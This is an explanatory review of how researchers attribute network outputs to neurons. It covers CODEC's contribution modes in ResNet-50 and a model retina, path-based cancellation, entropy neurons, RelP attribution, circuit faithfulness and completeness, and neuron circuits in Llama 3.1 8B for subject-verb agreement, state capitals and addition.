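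Cancellation depends on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces it. For neurons, the researchers therefore recommend the plain estimate when many prompt pairs are available and the corrected version for a single pair. They advise using either estimate to list candidate neurons, then ablating those one by one to identify any false positives. To look for neurons missing from the list, one can ablate random groups of the remaining neurons and calculate how large an overlooked effect could still be.

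Their tests covered models of up to 12 billion parameters and compared the ranking of the neurons, not the size of the estimates. They also counted a neuron as important only if patching it changed the output, so all of these checks would miss a neuron whose removal the network fully compensates for.

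## How are groups of neurons that act together found?

A layer has too many combinations of neurons for researchers to switch off each one. They can instead calculate each neuron's contribution to the output on many inputs and look for neurons that tend to affect the output together. CODEC, which Melander and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, does this with a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds each image's contributions from a few learned patterns, called contribution modes. Finding the modes requires no class labels or access to the network's training data, but the researchers use labels afterwards to work out what each mode is for.

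### One number per channel

Melander and colleagues used conductance to calculate each channel's contribution to ResNet-50's highest logit on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each block they studied, they summed each channel's contributions over all positions to make a table with a row for every channel and a column for every image.

Before looking for groups, they measured how evenly the channels share the work. The Hoyer index for n channels with contributions cⱼ is

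H = (√n − Σ|cⱼ| / √Σcⱼ²) / (√n − 1).

The sparsity index is 0 if all channels contribute equally and 1 if one channel makes the entire contribution. For example, four channels that contribute 8, 4, 0 and 0 have an index of 0.66. Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer, and their sparsity increased with depth. Melander and colleagues conclude that only a small subset of channels matters for each classification.

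They also compared each channel's positive contributions with its negative ones. In early layers, channels that added a lot to the logit at some positions also subtracted a lot at others. This correlation weakened with depth, so a late channel's positive total was a poor predictor of its negative total. One possible explanation is that early channels detect edges and textures, which are similar at neighbouring positions, and that adding at some positions while subtracting at others removes the redundancy. The retina does something similar when light in the centre of a cell's receptive field excites the cell and light around the centre inhibits it.

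To measure dimensionality, they averaged the contributions over the images of each class and counted the principal components (independent directions of variation) needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance between classes. The number rose with depth and was higher for contributions than for activations. Some of the rise is to be expected because later blocks have more channels, but the channel count doesn't explain the difference between contributions and activations in the same layer.

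### From contributions to modes

The autoencoder receives the vector c of one image's channel contributions. An encoder, itself a small neural network, turns c into one number per mode, called a loading. It passes each loading through a sigmoid function, which squeezes it to between 0 and 1, and sets it to zero if it is below a threshold of 0.9. The autoencoder then rebuilds the contributions as Dz, where z is the list of loadings and D is the dictionary, a table with one column of channel weights for each mode. Training minimises

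‖c − Dz‖² + λ Σ|D|,

where the second term, with λ = 0.00005, pushes small weights in the dictionary towards zero. No weight may be negative. The dictionary has three times as many modes as the layer has channels, so a layer of 512 channels gets 1,536 modes.

With this threshold, a mode is either off or has a loading between 0.9 and 1. Because the loading of an active mode can barely vary, the autoencoder has to represent differences in strength by switching on different modes.

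Suppose a layer has four channels, and their contributions to the highest logit on four images are as follows.

| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Tiger | −2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Zebra | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Zebra behind a bush | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

Melander and colleagues keep only positive contributions for the modes, so the −1 and the −2 become zero. Two modes can then account for most of the variation. The first, (2, 1, 0, 0), is on for the horse and both zebras, and the second, (0, 0, 3, 1), is on for the tiger and both zebras. If we round the loadings to 1, the two modes rebuild the first three images exactly. For the last image they give (2, 1, 3, 1) instead of (2, 1, 2, 1), a squared error of 1. The squared deviations of the positive contributions from their channel averages total 10.5, so R²,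 the share of this variation that the modes account for, is 1 − 1/10.5, or about 0.90.

In ResNet-50, autoencoders reconstructed contributions and activations about equally well, with an average R² across layers of 0.85 for contributions and 0.84 for activations. Any advantage of contribution modes must therefore come from how they can be used.

Without the negative contributions, the modes no longer have additive completeness. In the toy table, the tiger's contributions add up to 2, but the positive ones add up to 4. Channel 1 lowers the tiger logit by 2, and no mode includes this effect. Unit C in the zebra network, which detects stripes but lowers the logit, would never appear in a mode for zebras. Melander and colleagues say that future work could include negative contributions.

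It is also unclear whether they separated positive from negative contributions before or after summing over positions. If a channel contributes +5 at one position and −4 at another, summing first leaves +1, while discarding the negative value first leaves +5. Their formula for convolutional networks sums first, but when describing the transformer experiments, they say they separated the signs first, as they had for convolutional networks. The difference would matter most in early layers, where channels often have large contributions of both signs.

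### Matching modes to classes

To find out which classes a mode is associated with, Melander and colleagues correlate its loadings over all 50,000 images with a list that has a 1 for each image of a given class and a 0 for every other image. In the toy example, each mode correlates at 0.58 with "zebra" because it is on for the two zebras and one other animal.

In ResNet-50, contribution modes matched classes better than single channels did, and also better than activation modes did, especially in the middle layers. Melander and colleagues count a mode as related to a class if the correlation is above 0.2, which is a loose standard. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so a mode that was fully on for all 50 panda images and 1,150 others would just pass. Such a mode may represent something that pandas share with other things, so it can be useful, but calling it a panda mode would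 be misleading.

The autoencoder never saw the labels, but it did have indirect access to the network's own answers. A contribution to the highest logit includes the gradient of that logit. After the last block, for instance, the contribution of a channel to "panda" is its average activation multiplied by a fixed panda weight. All images that the network classifies as pandas therefore share one set of weights, and all those it classifies as violins share another. An autoencoder trained on activations doesn't receive this information. Some of the closer match with classes, and perhaps some of the higher dimensionality, may come from the choice of target. A target that does not depend on the predicted class would make a fairer comparison. (In parts of a vision transformer, activation modes matched classes better, yet contribution modes were still better at showing which units to remove.)

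### Removing or keeping a mode's channels

Melander and colleagues then tested the modes by intervention. They took the mode that best matched a class and ranked the channels by their weights in it. In the ablation test, they removed the top channels, and in the preservation test, they kept only those. They varied the percentage of channels in both tests and divided the accuracy after each intervention by the normal accuracy. For comparison, they recorded the same ratio for another class chosen at random.

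Two curves show the fraction of normal accuracy that the target and off-target classes keep at each percentage of channels removed. The score is the area between the curves divided by the area under the off-target curve. For example, if the target class keeps 20 per cent of its normal accuracy on average and the off-target class keeps 80 per cent, the score is (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75. A score of 0 means that the damage was not specific to the target.

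Removing 2 per cent of the layer's channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched the spider class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only those channels produced a network that could classify black widows and little else. Across ImageNet's classes, removing channels chosen from contribution modes caused more specific damage than removing those chosen from activation modes, and fewer channels had to be removed before the network could no longer recognise the target class at all. The effect increased sharply between blocks 6 and 7.

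Melander and colleagues also tested a broader category, dogs. ImageNet has labels for many dog breeds, but the network has no "dog" output. They marked all the dog images, added together every mode whose correlation with that mark was above 0.2, and removed the top channels of the combined mode in blocks 12 to 15. The network could no longer classify dogs, while other classes were largely unaffected. Keeping only those channels had the opposite effect. They describe this as finding a pathway that has no label. The network was trained without a general "dog" label, but they needed one to choose the modes.

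These interventions show that the selected channels matter for the target class. It is less clear whether they test modes. A mode is a pattern of contributions that appears on some images, but the experiment reduces it to a list of channels and removes each one on every image. If a channel belongs to several modes, removing it damages them all. With an autoencoder trained on activations, researchers can subtract a single pattern from the layer and leave the rest in place. They can't do this with a contribution pattern, because they calculate contributions from the network's activations and gradients, and the network doesn't pass those contributions to later layers.

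The tests also don't show that an autoencoder is needed to choose the channels. A simpler method would be to average the contributions over all panda images and take the channels with the highest averages. For pandas, that average had a correlation of 0.6 with the best-matching mode, so the two methods would probably choose some of the same channels. The main comparison was with activation modes, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from measuring contributions and how much from grouping them. Shah and colleagues had already made a ResNet-50 stop recognizing chain-link fences by removing eight filters, without looking for groups.

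Using a randomly chosen off-target class also makes the test easy. A harder test would check whether the network can still recognise a tarantula, another spider in ImageNet, after losing its black widow channels.

### Retraining the autoencoder

If the modes are part of how the network works, retraining the autoencoder should find them again. Melander and colleagues retrained it on four blocks with different random seeds, and separately varied the threshold, dictionary size, encoder size, weight penalty and ban on negative weights. Different seeds gave nearly identical results. The specificity of ablations was similar across all the settings they tried, and always increased in deeper layers.

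However, they compared the modes only after adding together, for each class, all modes with a correlation above 0.2 with that class. Suppose one run groups channels 1 and 2 into one black widow mode and puts channel 3 in another, while a second run puts channel 1 alone and groups channels 2 and 3. The pooled results are the same, even though the runs disagree about the groups. The check therefore shows that the channels associated with a class are stable, but it doesn't show that they form the same groups in each run. Instability between runs is a serious concern with sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) cites a paper by Paulo and Belrose titled *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*.

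Larger dictionaries produced more modes related to each class, but the sums of those modes stayed much the same, which Melander and colleagues take to mean that the extra modes were redundant. The number of modes therefore depends partly on the dictionary and can't be taken as the number of separate computations in the network. The dictionary did need more modes than the layer has channels. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the value used in the main experiments, lowered R², but R² stayed between 0.7 and 0.95 across all settings.

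### What a mode picks out in an image

The modes say which channels act together but not what in the image sets them off. For this, Melander and colleagues trace the effect of a mode's top channels back to the pixels. The value of the map at pixel i is

Cᵢ = xᵢ × Σ (∂y/∂h) × (∂h/∂xᵢ),

where h is a channel's activation at one position, and the sum covers the selected channels at all positions. A pixel scores highly if it strongly affects those channels and they in turn affect the output. The formula uses gradients at the actual image only, which saves computing time but brings back the risk of saturation.

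The researchers show maps for two modes in block 7 that correlate with "violin". Across images of different classes, the maps highlight features such as shiny wood and hands, which would explain how a mode can be useful for violins without being exclusive to them. However, the maps are heavily processed, since the researchers keep only positive values, filter out noise, increase the contrast and use the result as a mask over the photograph. Names such as "shiny wood" are their own interpretation of a few examples, whereas Bau and colleagues had human raters check the labels from Network Dissection.

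### Groups of cells in a model retina

CODEC's second application is to a network that predicts how retinal ganglion cells respond to natural scenes. The network has three layers. The first two have eight channels each, and each channel represents a type of interneuron, a cell between the light receptors and the ganglion cells. The last layer predicts the responses of 4 to 17 recorded ganglion cells. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had earlier found that hidden units in such models correlate highly with recordings from real interneurons, even though those recordings were not used to fit the models.

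A retina has no highest logit, so Melander and colleagues needed another target. They chose surprisal,

I(x) = −log₂ P(x),

which is large when the cells' joint response x is improbable. They estimate it from (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), the squared distance of the response from the average response μ, adjusted for the covariance Σ between cells. Suppose two cells each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If both fire one unit above average, the squared distance is 1.1. If one fires a unit above average and the other a unit below, it is 10, because these cells usually rise and fall together.

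A positive contribution therefore makes the whole population's response more unusual, but it doesn't necessarily make a cell fire, since an unusually quiet moment can also have high surprisal. To connect modes to cells, Melander and colleagues correlated the modes' loadings with each cell's firing rate over time, then sorted the cells into three clusters based on these correlations. The modes from the first and second layers produced nearly the same clusters. This agreement is reassuring, but the two results aren't independent, because the second layer gets its input from the first and both comparisons use the same firing rates.

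The gradient of a ganglion cell's response with respect to the stimulus shows which visual pattern would drive the cell at that moment. When only one mode was active, different cells could have similar patterns. When several modes were active, a cell's pattern varied with the combination, from the familiar bright centre and dark surround to oriented stripes and textures. In this account, a ganglion cell's receptive field changes from moment to moment, depending on which groups of interneurons are acting on it.

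These results come from the model, and experiments have yet to test whether interneurons in tissue with the visual features it identifies drive the predicted patterns of ganglion cell activity. Melander and colleagues also suggest that these patterns are error-correcting, so the population's message would survive noise in individual cells. One could test the predicted changes in receptive fields by stimulating two types of interneuron, separately and together, and checking whether a ganglion cell's sensitivity shifts as the model predicts. Asari and Meister's experiments with single bipolar cells show that part of this test is feasible.

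### Other ways to group neurons by effect

Spectral Relevance Analysis, an earlier method than CODEC, also finds patterns in contributions. As *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes, it calculates an explanation for every input and then clusters the explanations. In a model that predicts the strength of concrete, one cluster contained high predictions that relied on a high cement content, and another contained low predictions that relied on the concrete's young age. The method groups inputs by the features that mattered for them, and can do so without analyzing hidden neurons.

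Earlier evidence also indicates that grouping channels by activation can hide differences in how a network uses them. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) examined VGG-16 channels that all responded to dogs' legs. Their contributions differed with the colour and length of the fur, which suggests that the network used them to tell similar dogs apart.

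In the closest earlier work, *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) used layer-wise relevance propagation to calculate how much each hidden neuron contributed to the prediction for each image of a class. This gave one vector of contributions per image. They then fitted a mixture of bell curves to these vectors to find one or more typical patterns for each class. For the class "carton", one pattern showed the network relying on a Chinese watermark, and another showed it relying on the cats that sat in some of the cartons.

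Patterns of contributions were much sparser than patterns of activations. For VGG-16, the sparseness score was 37.1 for contributions and 11.4 for average activations. Dreyer and colleagues also removed the most important neurons according to each pattern and measured the fall in the logit. Contributions scored slightly higher on this test, at 12.2 compared with 11.1 for average activations. Patterns of activations were more stable when the researchers repeated the procedure on different subsets of the data. Unlike CODEC, their method must be given the class in advance and assigns each image to one pattern. CODEC can explain an image with several modes and use the same mode for different classes.

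Other methods look for directions instead of sets of channels. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a method that searches a layer for the few directions that contribute most to the prediction. A second version divides the layer into several such groups of directions.

In language models, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, brought gradients into the training of sparse autoencoders. An ordinary autoencoder tries to rebuild activations and treats all errors of the same size as equally bad. But they found that the effect of a disturbance of a given size can vary by as much as a thousandfold, depending on its direction. Their version chooses which dictionary entries to use on each input according to

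zᵢ + β zᵢ |dᵢ · ∇L|,

where zᵢ is the strength of entry i, dᵢ is its direction, ∇L is the gradient of the model's prediction loss, and β sets how much the gradient counts. An entry that is weakly active but strongly affects the prediction thus has a better chance of selection.

In GPT-2, adding one of the resulting directions to the activations raised the probability of its associated tokens, on average, more than five times as much as adding a direction from a comparable ordinary autoencoder. Most of the gain came from having fewer directions with no effect on their tokens. Olmo and colleagues still train the autoencoder to rebuild activations, so its dictionary of directions describes what the layer contains, favoring what matters to the output, while CODEC's dictionary describes only the contributions.

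Another method groups neurons by activation first and then measures the groups' effect. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) divides the activations in each layer of VGG-16 into eight clusters, then calculates how much a cluster in an early block and one in a late block jointly contribute to the output. This can reveal groups that work together across layers, which CODEC doesn't address because it decomposes each layer separately. But the method can't separate neurons that respond alike and have different effects, because it clusters them together before measuring those effects.

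### Effects that cancel

In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), three of whom also co-authored CODEC, return to the question of how neurons combine across layers. They divide the output among complete paths, each of which runs from an input through one neuron in every layer to the output. To find a path's contribution, they multiply the gradients along its connections and add up the results as the input moves from the baseline to its actual value. Adding the contributions of all the paths through a neuron gives its conductance, and adding those of all the paths through a channel gives the contribution that CODEC uses.

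This makes it possible to tell whether an active neuron has a small contribution because its paths are weak or because strong paths cancel, the problem that Kramár and colleagues met in language models. Liu and colleagues found a case of cancellation in a small network for handwritten digits. One neuron in the first hidden layer was highly active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the logit for "3". It had 16,384 paths to that logit through the next two layers. The positive and negative paths were about as strong as those to the logits for "9", which the neuron raised, and "8", which it lowered, but they cancelled out. A single neuron in a small network doesn't show how common this is, but it weakens the inference that only a few channels are relevant when contributions are sparse, because some channels with contributions near zero may have strong effects in opposite directions.

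The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A network with 12 layers of 128 neurons and 784 inputs has about 10²⁸ of them. Liu and colleagues search for the strongest ones by building paths step by step. For each partial path, they calculate an upper limit on the contribution of any complete path that begins with it, and they always extend the partial path with the highest limit. Once a complete path contributes more than the upper limit for every unfinished one, no undiscovered path can contribute more. A laptop could find the strongest paths in a network of this size in reasonable time.

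They also applied the method to a model of the mouse retina and traced its changing receptive fields to interactions between excitatory and inhibitory pathways through different cell types. CODEC's modes had linked such changes to combinations of only positive contributions.

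## Which neurons produce a language model's answer?

A neuron at the final token of a transformer has a direct path to the output, so researchers can calculate part of its effect from the model's weights without switching anything off. The rest of its effect passes through later layers, and a search for the neurons that produce an answer has to include this indirect effect too.

### How a neuron writes to the main stream

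The running list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token is its main stream (researchers usually call it the residual stream). In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. It starts as a list that stands for the token, and every layer then adds the output a of its attention block and the output m of its MLP. After layer l, the stream is

rₗ = rₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ.

Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 at every token. Each neuron j has an output vector wⱼ of 4,096 weights that stays the same on every input. The neuron multiplies this vector by its activation hⱼ, and the sum of these products across the layer is the MLP block's output. A neuron therefore always writes in the same direction, by an amount that depends on the input.

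After the last layer, the model normalises the stream, dividing it by its size S, and compares the result with a vector uₜ for each token t in its vocabulary:

logitₜ = (uₜ · r) / S.

Since r is a sum, the logit is also a sum, and neuron j's term in it is

direct effect of j on logit t = hⱼ × (uₜ · wⱼ) / S.

For example, suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, S is 4, and the product uₜ · wⱼ is 3 for "are" and 1 for "is". The neuron directly adds 1.5 to the logit for "are" and 0.5 to the logit for "is", a difference of 1 in favour of "are". The products depend only on the weights. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to list the tokens a neuron promotes.

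The formula covers only neurons at the last token, because the model predicts the next token from the stream at that position. A neuron at an earlier token can affect the prediction only indirectly, when attention carries its information forward. Such indirect effects are common in early layers. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neuron in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that contributed most to the correct next token. In the lowest layer, that neuron was at an earlier token more than half the time.

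### Neurons that act through the normalisation

Even at the last token of the last layer, the formula can miss most of a neuron's effect. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in GPT-2 Small that have unusually large output vectors but barely change any logit relative to the others. Training penalises large weights, so these vectors probably have some other effect.

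These vectors point in directions that have almost no influence when the model compares the stream with its vocabulary to compute the logits. GPT-2 Small's stream has 768 dimensions and about a dozen such directions. A neuron that writes in these directions makes the stream larger, which increases S, and dividing by a larger S brings all the logits closer together.

Suppose a stream has three entries, (3, 4, 0), and the model divides each entry by the stream's length, which is 5, then multiplies by 10. Token A's logit comes from the first entry and token B's from the second, so the logits are 6 and 8, and B has a probability of 88 per cent. A neuron then adds 12 to the third entry, which neither token uses. The stream's length becomes 13, the logits fall to 2.3 and 3.1, and B's probability drops to 68 per cent. The formula gives the neuron a direct effect of zero on both tokens, even though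 the neuron has made the model less certain of its top answer, which is still B.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its mean and measured the change in the model's loss, first letting S respond and then holding S at its original value. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six of the "entropy neurons". In some cases the direct effect, measured with S held fixed, was only a small fraction of the total. The researchers also found entropy neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

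### Testing a whole circuit

To explain an answer, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of units and connections that produces the behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues look for these circuits among MLP neurons. They count a neuron as a separate unit at each token because its role may differ between tokens.

They evaluate a circuit C with two measures. Let m be the behaviour of interest, such as the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is", averaged over the test sentences. Write m(M) for its value in the intact model, m(C) for its value when everything outside the circuit is set to its mean, m(C̄) for its value when the circuit itself is set to its mean, and m(∅) for its value when both are. Then

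circuit faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

circuit completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If m is 5 in the intact model, 1 with everything ablated, 4.6 with only the circuit working and 1.2 with only the circuit ablated, faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. (A low completeness score is good, despite the name.)

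Measuring only faithfulness would miss backup neurons. In the OR gate, if ablated neurons are set to zero, a circuit containing only h₁ has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But h₂ keeps the output at 1 when h₁ is switched off, so completeness is also 1, the worst result. Adding h₂ to the circuit lowers completeness to 0.

### RelP

Choosing the circuit requires computing every neuron's contribution at every token. Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients for this, then switched to relevance patching (RelP), which is faster. They developed RelP at the same time as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), whose paper *RelP* named it.

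Like activation times gradient, RelP multiplies the change in a neuron's activation from its baseline by a gradient. However, RelP calculates the gradient in a simplified copy of the model, which gives the same output on the current input but treats some of its internal values as constants.

| Operation | What the model computes | What RelP does in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The stream divided by its size S | Holds S fixed |
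| SiLU, the nonlinear function | x × σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1 | Holds σ(x) fixed |
| Attention | A weighted sum of information from several tokens | Holds the weights fixed |
| Gate | The product of two numbers | Halves the gradient |

SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU defined as x · σ(x), is an example of where this can help. It reaches its lowest point, about −0.28, at x = −1.28. The curve is flat there, so the ordinary gradient is zero and the input seems to contribute nothing. RelP treats σ(x) as a constant, 0.22, so the input's contribution is −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which is the function's whole output.

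The gradient must be halved because each MLP activation in Llama is the product of two numbers, both calculated from the residual stream. In the AND gate example, activation times gradient gave twice the true total, and halving the gradient gives each neuron the correct attribution of 1/2.

The same argument works for a full MLP neuron. With σ held at a constant s, its activation is

h(x) = s × (g · x) × (v · x),

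where x is the neuron's input from the stream, and g and v are its two sets of input weights. Multiplying each entry of x by its gradient and adding up the results gives

Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂h/∂xᵢ = s (g · x)(v · x) + s (g · x)(v · x) = 2h.

Halving this gives h, the correct value. Without the correction, each MLP on a path would double the path's contribution, so the contribution of a path through five MLPs would be 32 times too large.

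With these rules, the contributions of all entries of the stream at any layer, summed over the tokens, equal the logit, so RelP achieves additive completeness with a single backward pass. This is guaranteed only when the baseline is zero. If the baseline comes from another sentence, the contributions may not add up to the difference between the outputs, because the simplified copy matches the real model on only one of the two sentences.

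RelP doesn't solve every problem with gradients. On the OR gate with both neurons on, the output is s − ReLU(s − 1) with s = 2. Holding the ReLU's slope fixed turns this into s − (s − 1), which doesn't depend on s, so both neurons still get zero credit. Llama's MLPs don't subtract constants like this, but other forms of saturation could remain. RelP also misses effects that act through the numbers it holds fixed. Because it holds S constant, it can credit an entropy neuron only for its negligible direct effect. It also gives a neuron no credit for changing which tokens an attention head attends to.

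Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP's estimates with the effects of real interventions on 100 pairs of sentences like "Mary gave the apple to". For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the true effects, compared with 0.006 for activation times gradient. They summed the scores across each block's output, so the result doesn't show that RelP is equally accurate for single neurons. A better test of its accuracy for single neurons is whether the circuits it selects work in the original model.

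### Two hundred neurons for subject and verb

Arora and colleagues tested circuits on subject–verb agreement, using a benchmark from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). Each example is a pair of unfinished sentences that call for different verb forms, like "The parents" and "The parent". Some sentences put other words between the subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs to calculate each unit's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B. They took the units with the highest contributions as the circuit and tested it on 40 other pairs.

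Earlier work usually looked for neurons in the MLP's output, after the model has projected the activations back to the residual stream. Circuits made from the activations before that projection were about 100 times smaller for the same performance. Suppose a neuron's output vector is (1, 1, 1, 1). A single activation captures the neuron's whole effect, but in the output that effect is spread over four entries, which also include the effects of every other neuron. The model applies its nonlinear function to each activation separately, so each can have a separate role, whereas no entry of the output has special status.

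The contributions fit this account. The activations' contributions varied more in size than those of the other representations and had more extreme values, so a few activations could make up a large part of the total. The activations' contributions were also spread more evenly across the layers. Among the MLP outputs, the highest contributions were concentrated in the last two layers.

Circuits of neurons found with integrated gradients were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. RelP removed this difference, and about 200 neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. A neuron circuit this small was unexpected because Marks and colleagues had considered neurons too hard to interpret to be useful units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes the result more cautiously, as holding in some settings.

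The 200 neurons are fewer than one in 2,000 of those at a single token, and each sentence has several tokens. During the test, the other neurons keep their average activations, which can supply whatever the sentences have in common, such as the need for a verb. The 200 neurons therefore account for the choice between singular and plural in these sentence patterns, but the model may need many more to produce a verb at all. The test sentences also follow the same patterns as the training sentences, so they can't show whether the circuit handles agreement in ordinary writing.

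When Arora and colleagues calculated contributions from single sentences instead of pairs, with a baseline of zero, MLP activations still gave much smaller circuits than the other neuron-based representations, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients. Both findings held when they set ablated units to zero instead of to their means.

They also looked at what the neurons in a 500-unit circuit respond to. For "The secretaries near the cars", the important neurons at "secretaries" and "near" were mostly in the middle layers and responded to whether nouns are singular or plural. One in layer 17 was active on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", the last word before the verb, the most important neurons were mostly in late layers and related more to the verb. One in layer 29 was active just before forms of "to be" in English, Dutch and Italian. This suggests that the model computes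 whether the subject is singular or plural where the subject occurs, carries that information forward, and converts it into a verb form at the end. The contributions support the choice of neurons but not each step of this account, because the descriptions of what the neurons respond to come from the texts that activate each one most.

### Connections between neurons

A circuit also includes connections between neurons, called edges. The weight of an edge is the share of the later neuron's activation that comes from the earlier one, multiplied by the later neuron's contribution to the output. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4, of which 1 comes from an earlier neuron, and contributes 2 to the logit. The edge between them then has a weight of 1/4 × 2 = 0.5.

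Arora and colleagues calculated each edge in two ways, counting either every route between the two neurons or only those that avoid the MLPs in between. Leaving out the indirect routes gave better circuits, probably because those routes already appear as separate edges. Starting from the 1,000 neurons with the highest contributions, they reached a faithfulness of over 80 per cent with a fraction of the possible edges. They give that fraction as both about 100,000 edges and 10 per cent, but these figures don't agree, because 1,000 neurons have at most about 500,000 pairs, and 10 per cent of that is 50,000. Either figure is too many edges for a person to read one by one.

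### The MIB benchmark

To compare RelP with other methods, Arora and colleagues used MIB, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB* as a common test for finding circuits. Its units are attention heads and whole MLPs instead of neurons. The score is the average distance between the circuit's faithfulness and 1 as the circuit grows from nothing to the full model:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − faithfulness(Cₖ)| dk,

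where Cₖ is the circuit with a share k of the model's edges. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size would score 0.1, and lower is better.

| Method | Names task | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Activation times gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
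| Integrated gradients (IG-inputs) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

All the methods in the table except random selection scored edges and used a matched input as the baseline. Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best method on the benchmark, but its average ties with that of activation times gradient, which also needs a single backward pass. RelP beats every other method only on the hard science questions. They also report the best of several versions of RelP, which gives it a slight advantage. The other results date from the original benchmark, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entrants did well by combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects. The evidence for using RelP on neurons therefore comes from the agreement experiments rather than from MIB.

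### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known example in the paper is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could answer it in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital, Austin. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had found evidence of these steps in a Claude model, using features from a separately trained network. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

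The researchers used the sum of the five highest logits as the output and kept the 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5 per cent of it. From these, they picked by hand 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six clusters that matched the categories from the Claude study. To test a cluster, they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each cluster.

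| Cluster | Neurons | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Yes |
| State | 6 | No |
| Dallas | 2 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | Yes |

The changes in the model's output matched the clusters' labels. Suppressing the "Texas" cluster, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state, as expected if those neurons supply the state but not the instruction to name its capital.

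Llama has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and one in layer 23, from the "say a capital" cluster, had a consistent effect across 50 such questions. Its automatic description is the word "is" in references to state capitals. Scaling its activation to between zero and twice its normal value could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the examples. If Llama had only memorised that "Dallas" goes with "Austin", we would have no particular reason to expect "Texas" instead. The experiment therefore supports the idea that Llama finds the state before the capital.

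The selection of the 23 neurons is a weakness, because the researchers already knew which categories they were looking for and left out more than nine-tenths of the neurons their method had found. The steering results show that the chosen neurons can change the answer in the expected way, but not that they are its main cause. Multiplying an activation by as much as 4, or reversing its sign, may also push the model into states it never reaches on its own.

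The researchers also removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand because these appeared in every dataset and at many tokens. These neurons are unlikely to explain why the answer is Austin and not Sacramento, so removing them makes the circuit easier to read. But a neuron that is always active can still be essential, like unit A in the zebra network when every image has stripes. The choice of output also matters. If a neuron raises "Austin" by 3 and lowers "Texas" by 3, and both are among the top five tokens, its contributions to their sum cancel, even though it strongly affects which one the model picks.

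### Neurons that add

Arora and colleagues also traced circuits for 10,000 addition problems, using every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. They scored each neuron by how well its contribution distinguished sums ending in a given digit from all other sums. The score is the probability that the neuron contributes more to a randomly chosen problem whose sum ends in that digit than to one whose sum does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. One neuron in layer 28 scored 0.998 for sums ending in 2, and every digit had at least one neuron that scored 0.9 or higher.

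A search over hundreds of thousands of neurons could find a few that score well by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search for the remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9, which have no special role in decimal addition. No neuron scored far from 0.5, which makes the main result much more convincing. They did find one neuron that separates odd from even sums and one that separates multiples of 5 from other sums, but both properties follow from the last digit.

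The automatic descriptions would not have led anyone to these neurons. One neuron contributes in a clean pattern to sums ending in 7, but its description is about the format of years in texts on American presidents and history. The description mentions the digit only by accident, in examples such as "2017", so a person searching the descriptions for "addition" would have missed the neuron.

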